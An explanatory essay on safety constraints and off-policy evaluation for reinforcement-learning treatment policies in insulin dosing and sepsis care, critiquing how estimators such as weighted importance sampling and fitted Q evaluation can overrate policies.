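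For insulin, let h(policy) be the average amount of low glucose per day under a policy, and let the current policy be the one the patient already follows. The algorithm takes in data and puts out a new policy, and it has to satisfy

Pr[h(new policy) − h(current policy) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward, subject to a limit, δ, on the probability of returning a policy that increases episodes of low blood sugar. If δ is 0.05, it may return such a policy at most 5% of the time. This error can happen because an unlucky few months of records could make a harmful policy look safe. The 5% is neither the patient's chance of a low nor the amount by which lows may rise.

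The algorithm enforces the limit with a safety test. It uses part of the data to find a promising candidate, then uses the rest to estimate how the candidate would change the amount of low glucose. It calculates an upper confidence bound on that change and accepts the candidate only if the bound is no higher than zero. With Student's t-test, one of the methods Thomas and colleagues name, the bound is

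average estimated change + t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of days and t depends on δ.

Suppose the estimates average 0.3 percentage points less time below 70, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 2 points. With δ = 0.05 and 100 days of data, the bound is −0.3 + 1.66 × 0.2, or +0.03. This is above zero, so the candidate fails even though it probably reduces time below 70. With 150 days, the bound is −0.03 and the candidate passes. At δ = 0.01, it would need about 245 days.

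The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when bad lows are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, another method they name, requires only a known range for each day's estimate, but it needs much more data. If the estimates could range over 20 points, the candidate above would need about 18 years of data at δ = 0.05.

If no candidate passes, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution, and the patient stays on the current treatment. An ordinary algorithm always returns its best guess, however little data it has. Staying on the current treatment may mean waiting months for an improvement that the data already support, but a new treatment must pass the test before it replaces the current one.

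Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm for diabetes treatment in a detailed metabolic simulator. A policy set how much insulin a person should inject before each meal, and each day counted as one outcome. They compared it with a similar algorithm that had no safety test but whose reward penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the comparison algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found better policies that passed its safety test with three to six months of data.

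The policies that increased lows also earned less reward than the patient's original policy, so the results don't suggest that the penalty for lows was too small. The ordinary algorithm chose these worse policies because it relied on noisy estimates. A larger penalty would not necessarily have fixed that, but requiring strong evidence before any change did. The experiment therefore supports the safety test more than it supports limiting lows separately instead of penalizing them in the reward, since a designer could apply the same test to a total reward that includes the penalty.

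### A reward drawn by the patient

In both approaches described so far, the designer sets the trade-off, but the same patient may want tight glucose control during pregnancy and more protection from low blood sugar before a long drive. Emerson and colleagues developed PAINT, a method that lets patients adjust a policy learned offline from past records.

The patient looks at a chart of past glucose and insulin and draws a line underneath it, high where the system was doing what the patient wants and low where it wasn't. A neural network learns to predict the height of the line, from −1 to +1, and then labels the rest of the records. The system starts from a policy trained on Magni's curve, which the researchers call verifiably safe, and adjusts it to maximise

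λ × (expected total of the patient's reward) − (new dose − safe policy's dose)²

The patient controls λ with a slider. A high setting gives the drawn preferences more weight, and a low setting keeps doses close to the safe policy.

Emerson and colleagues call this a safety constraint, but in this formula it works as a penalty, so a large enough gain in the patient's reward can justify any departure from the safe dose. The penalty is the same for an extra unit of insulin as for a missing one, although the extra unit is usually more dangerous. The safe policy also already contains a trade-off that the patient didn't choose, because it learned from a curve on which a glucose level of 70 is no worse than 280.

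The researchers tested the system on three virtual patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child), using preset mathematical functions in place of feedback drawn by real patients. When the feedback favoured a particular average glucose between 100 and 200 mg/dL, the system came within 5 mg/dL of the level that a PID controller reached with the same target, usually with lower risk on Magni's curve. Feedback meant to increase time in range raised it by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The largest increase came with a Magni risk about 17% higher than with no target set, so pursuing the patient's stated goal meant accepting more of the glucose levels that the original curve penalises.

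In one test, the simulated feedback favoured more insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but the system increased insulin after them, not before. Emerson and colleagues suggest that the system could not learn to increase insulin before meals because it was trained offline, on past records in which doses before meals varied too little.

Another test involved false lows, which happen when someone sleeps on the sensor. The feedback favoured higher doses when readings changed by more than 15 mg/dL in one step, so that the system would not cut insulin needlessly. Glucose varied slightly less afterwards. But a real low can look the same as it happens, and extra insulin would make it worse. A patient might be able to tell which it was from the chart later, but the policy has to choose a dose before then.

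The system also kept performing well when 80% of the labels had the wrong sign. Emerson and colleagues consider this a safety feature, and it does protect patients who make mistakes, but it also suggests that the feedback had limited influence. They think the test goals were already close to those of the controller that produced the records, so the results provide little evidence about how the system would work for a patient who wants something unusual.

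### Comparing a price with a limit

A hypothetical patient's current treatment, A, leaves glucose at 60 for 2% of the time, at 210 for 25% of the time, and at levels that carry no risk for the rest. Alternative B cuts the time at 210 to 10% and raises the time at 60 to 2.1%, while alternative C cuts the time at 210 to 15% and raises the time at 60 to 6%.

| Treatment | Time at 60 | Time at 210 | Average risk, Kovatchev | Average risk, Magni (2007) | No more lows than now |
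|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 2% | 25% | 3.7 | 2.9 | Yes |
| B | 2.1% | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7 | No |
| C | 6% | 15% | 2.9 | 3.6 | No |

C scores better than the current treatment on Kovatchev's curve, even though the patient would spend almost an hour more each day with blood sugar at 60, but it scores worse on Magni's. If the reward handles low blood sugar as a penalty, whether C is chosen over the current treatment depends on which published curve the designer happened to use.

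A limit like the one Thomas and colleagues used rules out C whichever curve is used. Given enough data to measure the difference, it also rules out B, which would spare the patient more than three and a half hours of high glucose a day while adding less than two minutes of lows. Both curves favour B, and many patients would too. The limit forbids any increase in lows above the level under the patient's current treatment, however large the benefit. This allows too many lows for someone who already has them often, and can block a worthwhile change for someone who has almost none.

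A designer could allow a small increase, or use a fixed ceiling such as the guideline limit of 4% of the time below 70. Either rule would accept B and reject C. But someone then has to justify 4% rather than 3%, which means judging how much low glucose is tolerable, much as when setting a penalty for it in the reward. The definition of a low matters too. If the limit counts minutes below 70, a policy can meet it by replacing several hours at 65 with one hour at 40.

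A limit such as "no more than an hour a day below 70" is easier for patients to understand than a multiplier of 3.5506. With a limit in place, the penalty for low blood sugar is needed only to choose among the policies that meet it. Fox and colleagues in effect combined a limit with a penalty when they discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 and ranked the rest by risk.

Thomas and colleagues let the user choose δ, the maximum allowed chance that an update makes lows more common. At δ = 0.05, an algorithm that updates a patient's policy every month could have up to a 46% chance of making lows more common at least once in a year, if the errors are independent. Keeping the yearly chance at 5% would require a δ of about 0.004 for each update, and the algorithm would then need far more data before it could change the policy. A patient who has frequent lows and wants a better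 policy soon might reasonably accept a higher δ than one who is already doing well.

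## Scoring a dosing policy from past records

The safety test that Thomas and colleagues designed for insulin requires an estimate of how much low blood sugar a new policy would cause, but the only data come from days when the patient followed a different policy. Sepsis researchers have the same problem, with higher stakes. Off-policy evaluation tries to make such estimates from old records, either by reweighting past patients or by predicting what would have happened to them under the new policy.

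### Reweighting past patients

Some past patients happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Importance sampling makes their outcomes count for more. For each decision in a patient's record, it calculates an importance ratio:

ratio = (chance that the new policy gives this treatment in this state) / (chance that doctors give it)

A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole course. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's return by the weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of patients. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead.

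In this example, three patients each have two dosing decisions. Doctors choose a high dose and a low dose equally often, while the new policy gives its preferred dose 90% of the time. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discounting.

| Patient | Ratios | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, given the preferred dose twice | 1.8 × 1.8 | 3.24 | +100 | 324 |
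| B, given it once | 1.8 × 0.2 | 0.36 | −100 | −36 |
| C, never given it | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.04 | −100 | −4 |

The last column adds up to 284. Ordinary importance sampling divides this by 3 and estimates the policy's value at 94.7. WIS divides it by 3.64, the sum of the weights, and gets 78.0. Both estimates are far above the patients' actual average return of −33.3 because they depend almost entirely on patient A.

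If doctors had given patient A's doses only 30% of the time, A's weight would be 9. The ordinary estimate would then be 287, although no policy can score above 100. WIS would give 91.5, and it always stays within the range of the recorded returns. Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the ordinary estimate is right on average over many datasets, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, while WIS varies less but is biased in small samples. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the WIS estimate is that patient's return, whatever the new policy recommends.

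On real sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that ordinary estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, so they used weighted methods instead. They warned that errors this large are also a reason to distrust the weighted estimates.

Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes doing this either by counting how often doctors gave each treatment in each state or by training a model to predict their choices. Small errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. If doctors give a treatment 50% of the time and the estimate is 40%, each ratio is 25% too large, and after ten such decisions the weight is more than nine times too large.

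### How the data run out

The AI Clinician, like many learned policies, recommends one fixed treatment in each state, so its probability of choosing any other treatment is zero. If a patient's recorded treatment differs from the recommendation even once, that patient's record gets zero weight in the policy's score.

If doctors match the policy half the time, the share of patients whose treatment matches it at all of ten decisions is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,024. The AI Clinician's Boston test set had 3,417 patients, so roughly three would match. Over 14 decisions, about the average course, the share falls to 1 in 16,384. The Boston test set would then probably contain no matching patient, and the 79,073 admissions in the eRI would contain about five.

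Real matches are less random than coin tosses, but they are still rare. Of 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment in each state matched only 167 patients. The patients who matched the learned policy were also unusual because their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group.

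The effective sample size is the number of patients who in practice carry the weight. Gottesman and colleagues count patients with a weight above zero. A common alternative also allows for unequal weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the three patients above, this is 3.64² / 10.63, or about 1.2.

To keep more patients, researchers often "soften" a fixed policy, as they did for the AI Clinician, by evaluating a version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining treatments. Every patient then has some weight, so counting non-zero weights no longer reveals a problem. But the softened policy still follows the recommendations ten times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so patients who match all ten decisions carry about 90% of the weight on average. If the data contain no such patients,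 WIS gives most of the weight to whoever came closest, however poor the match.

A confidence interval may not reveal the shortage either. Komorowski and colleagues calculated the AI Clinician's by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same patients and recalculates the estimate. If three survivors carry nearly all the weight, almost every new sample will give a score close to +100. The interval will be narrow because resampling cannot add deaths among matching patients who aren't in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the bias in WIS may carry over to the bootstrap interval.

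When the only reward comes at the end, a patient's treatment has to match the policy throughout to count as evidence. When there is a reward at every step, as in glucose control, a step-by-step version of weighted importance sampling (WIS) can weight each reward by the decisions up to that point, so a patient whose treatment matches for three steps provides three steps of evidence. Step rewards are therefore easier to evaluate, which gives researchers a reason to use them that is unrelated to what patients value.

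### Predicting what would have happened

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), avoids weights. It estimates the value of each treatment in each state, assuming that the patient follows the new policy from then on. It starts with a rough guess, often zero everywhere, and calculates a target for every recorded step:

target = reward + γ × (current estimate for the new policy's treatment in the next state)

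A model, often a neural network, learns to predict these targets from the state and the treatment. FQE then recalculates the targets with the improved estimates and repeats the process. The policy's score is the average estimate for the treatments it recommends in patients' first states.

Suppose a patient received a low dose, the reward at that step was zero, and the patient moved to a state where the new policy recommends a high dose. If the current estimate for that high dose is 60 and γ is 0.99, the target for the earlier low dose is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. The target is the same whether or not doctors gave the high dose next, so FQE can learn from every step of every patient's record.

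But the 60 may be little more than a guess if doctors almost never gave a high dose in that state, because the network then has to extrapolate from other states or other doses. Each round carries the error back to earlier decisions. Stopping too soon also biases the estimates. Each round moves information back by one step, so if FQE starts from zero and stops after five rounds, a death 14 steps after admission has no effect on the estimate for the first decision.

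Jiang and Li point out that researchers generally cannot measure this kind of bias from the data, so an estimate can be stable and still wrong. The same is true of estimates made by simulating patients with a model built from records. In the AI Clinician's model, simulated patients given the doctors' usual treatment died 22.47% of the time, compared with 22.5% of real patients. Komorowski and colleagues present this as evidence that the model fits. The match shows that the model reproduces the results of usual treatment, but a new policy's score depends on what happens when treatment differs from what doctors usually give.

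Doubly robust estimation combines prediction with reweighting. For one decision, each patient contributes

predicted value of the new policy + ratio × (actual return − predicted return for the treatment given)

Suppose doctors gave the recommended treatment to 10 of 20 similar patients, and 7 of those 10 survived. The treatment's average return is 40, but the model predicts 60. The ten patients who received something else have a ratio of zero, so each contributes the predicted 60. The ten who received the treatment have a ratio of 2, so each survivor contributes 60 + 2 × 40 = 140 and each death contributes 60 − 2 × 160 = −260. The average over all 20 is 40, so the correction removes the model's error.

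The method is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, its estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the ratios are good. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Confounding can easily cause this, because an unrecorded sign of severe illness distorts both the predicted outcomes and the estimated chance of treatment.

When few patients' recorded treatment matches the policy, there is also little data to correct the model's errors. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, weighted doubly robust estimates suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors. That advantage disappeared under a weighted method without a model, which suggests that it came largely from the model overestimating how well the policy would do. Tang and Wiens note that hybrid methods can also be less accurate than the methods they combine, despite their theoretical advantages.

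### The policy of giving no drugs

For each of their 500 models, the AI Clinician's developers used WIS to compare the learned policy with the doctors' treatment, random treatment, and giving no fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the models, giving neither scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Taken at face value, this means that sepsis patients would do better without fluids or vasopressors.

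Komorowski and colleagues replied that WIS discards patients who received any drug when it scores the no-drug policy, so it "only evaluates the healthiest patients". This explanation is surely right. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state. Doctors judge 700 to be well and give them no drug, and 5% of them die. The other 300 look ill and receive a drug, and 40% of them die, though 60% would have died without it.

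| Policy | Mortality | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 15.5% | 69 |
| No drugs, estimated by WIS | 5% | 90 |
| No drugs, if doctors actually did this | 21.5% | 57 |

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) ranks the no-drug policy well above the doctors' policy, although the no-drug policy would result in 60 more deaths. The 700 untreated patients all have the same weight, and the records don't show that they were healthier than the treated patients.

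WIS is supposed to correct for such differences. Suppose the records did separate the two groups, and doctors had left 10 of the 300 ill patients untreated, of whom 6 died. Each of those 10 would have a weight of 30 and each of the 700 a weight of 1, giving the correct estimate of 57. The correction fails if the records omit what made doctors treat some patients and not others, or if no patients similar to the treated ones went untreated.

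By explaining the no-drug score this way, Komorowski and colleagues concede that a harmful policy can outscore doctors because of which patients' treatment happened to match it. The AI Clinician's lead of 84.5 to 56.9 is therefore not enough to show that its policy is better without separate evidence that the patients whose records determine its score are comparable with the others.

The reply argues that the AI Clinician doesn't have this problem because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave, while a policy that benefited from the bias would mostly recommend no treatment. That makes it unlikely that untreated patients alone account for its score. But the AI Clinician learned its doses from a model of how patients respond, and its developers used WIS mainly to choose among the 500 results and to score the one they chose. So a bias in WIS could raise the score without making the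 policy recommend fewer drugs. Jeter and colleagues make a similar mistake when they say the system could learn to avoid difficult cases because WIS ignores them.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also say that the estimates for the doctors and the AI Clinician covered all patients, unlike the no-drug estimate. They later explain that importance sampling uses the parts of a patient's course where the two policies agree, and that little can be inferred where the policies differ. The later description is more accurate for the AI Clinician. The reply reports which doses the AI Clinician recommends, but not how ill the patients weighted most heavily in its estimate were or how long they stayed.

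Some of the AI Clinician's resampled estimates were higher than 86.5, the amount a policy would earn by saving every patient over an average course. Short courses could help to explain this, because a survivor with a course of only four steps earns about 96. Estimates that high would be unsurprising if the heavily weighted patients were mostly survivors with short courses, like the matching patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study.

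In Jeter and colleagues' rebuilt version, about 40% of the patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20. The best learned policy scored 40, which corresponds to 30% mortality. All of these patients had received both treatments, so the policy's higher score did not depend on including patients who never needed them. The score may still not reflect a real improvement, because a policy can also score well by departing from the doctors' decisions at the right moment, so that deaths don't count against it.

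### Withholding treatment from the sickest

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes how an off-policy estimate could overrate a policy that gives no treatment to critically ill patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so almost all of those who died received something the policy would not have given. The weights on their records fall towards zero, and most of the negative rewards disappear from the estimate. Nanayakkara and colleagues considered this problem serious enough to leave off-policy estimates out of their own sepsis study.

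The policy's doses can be sensible for every other patient. They can even match the doctors' doses for nine steps and differ only at the tenth, when a patient collapses and the doctors give a high dose of vasopressor. That one mismatch removes the patient's death from the policy's score but not from the doctors' score.

Learning from old records can produce a policy that undertreats patients. Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because it lacked data on untreated patients. The same lack of data would keep weighted importance sampling (WIS) from detecting the harm. In their study, never treating anyone appeared to outperform every other policy under a weighted estimate.

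Gottesman and colleagues recommend always inspecting the distribution of the weights. They also tested how much the learned policy depended on how patients' states were defined. They sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices, even though the patients were the same. A hospital would have little reason to trust the score of a policy this unstable.

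In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that old records are most reliable for refining current practice. They explain that a policy close to what doctors already do will match the treatment more patients received, which gives a larger effective sample. The drawback is that researchers can best evaluate the policies that would change treatment least. A policy as different from normal practice as the AI Clinician's might be much better or much worse, and the records provide the least evidence about it.

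### Lower mortality where doctors agreed

Researchers often support a policy's score with a simpler chart, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where doctors and the policy agreed. Komorowski and colleagues highlighted such a result in the summary of their 2018 paper, and readers can easily take it as evidence that following the AI Clinician saves lives.

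Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of chart for their own learned policy, random treatment and no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

For the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive more drug and die more often, so mortality is lowest where the difference is zero. In the example of 1,000 patients, the chart would show 5% mortality among patients who got no drug and 40% among those who got it, even though the drug was saving lives.

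The other two curves look similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large. The researchers split them into four bands with equal numbers of patients, so the typical doses in the lower three bands are all close to zero on a chart wide enough to show the largest doses. A policy's curve therefore looks almost the same as the curve for no treatment unless the policy recommends the top band.

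Averaging each patient's differences over time can also hide disagreement. Komorowski and colleagues point out that a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. When they added up the differences regardless of direction, the charts looked different.

The AI Clinician's charts also varied between databases. Jeter and colleagues observed that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston data but no change in mortality in the eRI data. The developers attributed the difference to the smaller Boston sample and to uncertainty about restricting fluids. Both explanations are plausible, but if giving less fluid than recommended does no harm, the eRI chart gives little support for the recommended amount.

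Adjusting for recorded severity, as the vasopressin study did, makes such comparisons more useful but cannot remove hidden confounding.

Asking doctors what dose they would have given avoids relying on which patients survived. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed ten patients' records to three intensive care consultants, who gave a dose and a measure of their uncertainty. On average, 70% of the resulting ranges included the vasopressor dose the patient had received, but only 47% included the AI Clinician's dose. The AI Clinician's dose was outside all three ranges 23% of the time, compared with 3% for the recorded dose. For fluids, the AI Clinician did slightly better than the recorded treatment, at 62% compared with 58%. Three consultants are far too few for a firm conclusion, and a dose that all of them reject could still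 be better than theirs. But the vasopressor result is a reason for caution, particularly since the AI Clinician differed from normal practice mainly by recommending vasopressors more often.

### A score in the reward's own units

Suppose a hospital had unlimited data, complete records and no confounding, so it could estimate the value of any policy perfectly. It compares two sepsis policies. Policy A saves more patients than Policy B, but more of them suffer a lasting injury, such as an amputation or kidney failure that requires dialysis. One reward gives +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other also subtracts 50 for each lasting injury.

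| Policy | Survival | Lasting injury | Value, survival only | Value, with injury penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 25% | 64 | 51.5 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 60 | 57.5 |

Policy A is better under the first reward and policy B under the second, although every number in the table is correct. The ranking changes when the penalty for an injury exceeds 20 points, equivalent to a change of ten percentage points in a patient's chance of survival. More data would not help the hospital decide whether the penalty should be above or below 20.

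Weighted importance sampling (WIS) bases its weights only on which treatments the patients received, then multiplies each weight by a return calculated from the reward. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses the reward in its targets, and a doubly robust estimate uses it in both the predictions and the correction. All three methods take the designer's reward as given, so even a perfect evaluation will ignore amputations if the reward does.

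In their guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues likewise warn that a system rewarded only for blood pressure could cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor, even if the evaluation were perfect. An accurate evaluation based on blood pressure would also have favoured 546C88, the drug that increased deaths.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposes an estimator intended to reduce variance and defines seven rewards from different combinations of organ-failure scores, blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time. A more precise estimate of a policy's value under each reward would still not show which of the seven is right.

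Researchers could show the trade-off between survival and harm by estimating each outcome separately. The WIS weights can be applied to counts of deaths, amputations or patients on dialysis just as well as to total rewards. FQE can also predict each outcome separately, though this takes more computation. The hospital would then see that policy A saves two more patients in every 100 than policy B and injures 20 more, rather than only that policy A scores 64 and policy B scores 60. Each estimate would still be subject to small samples and confounding, and rare injuries would need even more matching patients than deaths do. The records would also have to include each outcome being estimated.

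## Testing the scores in simulators and with patients

Researchers cannot tell from old records whether an off-policy estimate is right, because the patients in them were not treated under the new policy. In a simulator, researchers can calculate the estimate from simulated records, then run the policy on new simulated patients and compare the estimate with the reward the policy actually produces.

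### Invented diseases with a known answer

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) made this comparison for eight invented diseases. Each disease has hidden states, which a program can infer only from symptoms, and 16 treatments that work only in some states. Remission earns the main reward, symptoms and treatments subtract a little, and an adverse event subtracts as much as remission earns. The highest possible total is 100.

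For each disease, the team simulated a trial of 131,072 patients that assigned treatments at random, with better treatments more likely. They trained seven learning methods on the results, four times each. They then estimated each policy's value from another 131,072 trial patients and compared the estimate with the policy's average return in 1,000 new simulated patients. Simulated standard care had a return of 39.3.

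| Learning method | True return | Typical error, WIS | Typical error, regression | Correlation of WIS with true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 18.5 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 0.90 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 0.91 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 10.7 | 106.4 | −0.33 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 10.9 | 93.5 | 0.20 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 35.0 | 46.9 | 0.25 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 36.2 | 50.6 | 0.12 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 61.4 | 23.0 | 0.11 |

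Weighted importance sampling (WIS) was accurate for behaviour cloning and AWAC, whose policies were the most likely to choose the same treatments as the trial, but both did worse than standard care. For the policies that a hospital might want to adopt, the typical error was between 11 and 36 points. EDAC did little better than random treatment, but an error of 61 points could make it look better than standard care. The regression method, which predicts returns directly, gave every CQL and DQN policy impossible values above 100.

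The negative correlation for CQL is weaker evidence against WIS than it seems, because CQL's average return varied only from 76 to 80 across the eight diseases. WIS might fail to rank policies that similar and still distinguish them from a bad one. The errors are stronger evidence against WIS. Hargrave and colleagues did not test fitted Q evaluation (FQE), so the results don't show whether it would have done better.

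These conditions were favourable because courses were short and treatment in the trial did not depend on anything hidden about the patient, so there was no confounding. Even so, few patients had received the treatments a policy would choose. If each of the 16 treatments were equally likely, a policy's first three choices would match the treatments of about 32 of 131,072 patients (1 in 16³). By comparison, the AI Clinician chooses among 25 dose combinations about 14 times per patient.

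Rare harms are even harder to detect. Standard care caused 31 adverse events per 10,000 patients. At about 100 points each, these events lower the average return by 0.3 points. An estimator with a typical error of 11 points could not detect a policy that doubled the number of these events.

The source of the training data also mattered. Hargrave and colleagues varied it in only one disease, where DQN scored 77.0 after training on the randomised trial and −59.6 after training on records of standard care. Hospital records are much more like the standard-care data.

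Wang and colleagues also run policies directly on simulated patients in *MedGym*, and they report organ failure and lactate safety separately instead of relying on one total. But the benchmark compares policies, not estimators. Each of its individual patient models learns from one patient's record, so its response to a dose that patient never received depends heavily on the assumed physiology. Another simulator, *ICU-Sepsis*, is built from the Boston records. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses *ICU-Sepsis* and warns that benchmark returns are not clinical evidence and that none of its policies is fit for clinical use.

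### Random doses that outscored doctors

With real records, researchers can at least check whether an estimator produces absurd results. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, comparing learned policies with a network that imitates doctors and with naive rules, such as random doses or the maximum dose of both drugs for everyone. An estimator that ranks a naive rule above doctors is probably wrong.

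One of the three rewards used NEWS2, a warning score based mainly on vital signs. At each step, it subtracts the patient's score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it subtracts another point if the patient dies. Under the doctors' actual treatment, the total reward averaged −4.39 per patient.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
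| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

WIS ranked random doses above the doctors. The doubly robust estimate ranked every policy above the doctors by at least 2.8 points, and placed maximum doses for everyone second in this table. It gave the imitation network −0.36, although a network that copies doctors should score close to −4.39.

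DQN had the best score in both columns, but its agreement with doctors was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation network. Luo and colleagues found that the model of doctors' behaviour made its largest errors on treatments to which it assigned low probabilities. Patients who received those treatments can get the largest weights, so the least reliable probabilities can have the most influence. Recalibrating the model made the largest weights larger.

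The best algorithm also depended on the reward. DQN came first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. With Raghu's organ-failure and lactate reward, imitating doctors came first more often than any reinforcement learning method, though some of the measures count agreement with doctors, which favours imitation. A claim that one algorithm treats sepsis better than another may therefore be true only for one reward.

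The reward also affected how accurately a model predicted a policy's value. With the two rewards that end in a large bonus or penalty, the biggest errors occurred where the predicted value was high, which suggests that the model often failed to predict which patients would die. The errors did not follow this pattern with the smoother NEWS2 reward.

### The same patients in shorter steps

The length of a time step can also change a score, as it did in the vasopressin study. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided 18,377 intensive care stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours. A policy earned 100 points for survival and none for death. They did not discount rewards when scoring, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate as a percentage. The doctors' value was 94.09, which corresponds to 5.9% mortality.

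The table covers policies that learned from four-hour steps. Sun and Tang selected and tested one for each step length.

| Test records divided into | WIS | Implied mortality | Effective sample size | FQE | Implied mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour steps | 97.58 | 2.4% | 26 | 94.11 | 5.9% |
| 2-hour steps | 91.35 | 8.7% | 45 | 95.43 | 4.6% |
| 4-hour steps | 94.92 | 5.1% | 162 | 95.30 | 4.7% |
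| 8-hour steps | 92.66 | 7.3% | 311 | 96.66 | 3.3% |

WIS estimates that the policy in the first row would prevent more than half of all deaths, while FQE estimates that it would perform about as well as the doctors. For the policy in the last row, WIS predicts more deaths than under the doctors and FQE predicts far fewer. The FQE intervals are less than half a point wide, but three of these four estimates fall outside their own intervals, so a narrow interval here does not mean that the estimate is reliable.

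During selection, the best WIS scores came close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, although they set the cut-offs by hand. At every step length, some candidates scored higher than the doctors on the validation patients, but on the test patients, 19 of the selected policies' 64 WIS and FQE scores were below the doctors' value. One policy scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of about two patients. Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on steps of one or two hours were the most stable, but also report that many learned policies chose treatments very differently from doctors.

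### A benefit that came from the reward

An estimate can look statistically sound and still be false. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients with known three-month outcomes. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the actual sample size, too small for importance sampling. FQE estimated that the learned policy scored 0.0069 points higher than the doctors (interval 0.0001 to 0.014).

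Adding a reward term for early neurological deterioration raised the advantage to 0.0101 and made it much more significant. The E-value for hidden confounding rose from 4.70 to 18.37, compared with 1.46 in the vasopressin study, so the stroke result looks far more robust by this measure.

Yet the study attributed the apparent benefit to confounding in the reward. A more severe stroke can affect both which drugs doctors choose and how many points the patient later loses, whatever the drugs do. Adding more reward terms confounded in this way can strengthen the result without any more benefit to patients.

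The choice of estimator affected a policy's estimated value even more than the choice of reward did. Across about 450 runs, the learning algorithm's own predictions of its policy's value were 5 to 131 times as high as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Studies that report the algorithm's own predictions as results may greatly overstate the benefit.

### Checking recommendations patient by patient

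Clinicians can spot errors in individual cases that an average score can hide. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2021), Ji, Oberst and colleagues looked for sepsis patients for whom a learned model recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then compared the model's predictions with what had happened in hospital. The model was biased towards predicting discharge, and it tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, perhaps because few patients had received them. It also predicted that some patients would be discharged while still on vasopressors, which an intensive care doctor would recognise as implausible. Predictions like these could produce a high estimated value.

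Auditors can also change a patient's measurements and check how the recommended dose changes. For example, if they lower only the blood pressure and the policy then recommends less vasopressor, that needs an explanation. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, based such changes on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines and used them to test two policies trained on MIMIC-III.

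Their main concern is that a policy could copy doctors who withdraw treatment from dying patients. Doctors may stop vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care, but the records may show only low blood pressure followed by no drug. A policy that learned this pattern could withhold treatment from someone who might recover. The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove such patients from their data for a similar reason.

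FQE uses recorded outcomes, so Ren and Liao's claim that it assesses only imitation seems too strong. However, it does not test whether a recommendation makes clinical sense. Their audit checks this, but only against current guidelines, so it can identify a dangerous dose but cannot show that an unusual one would save lives.

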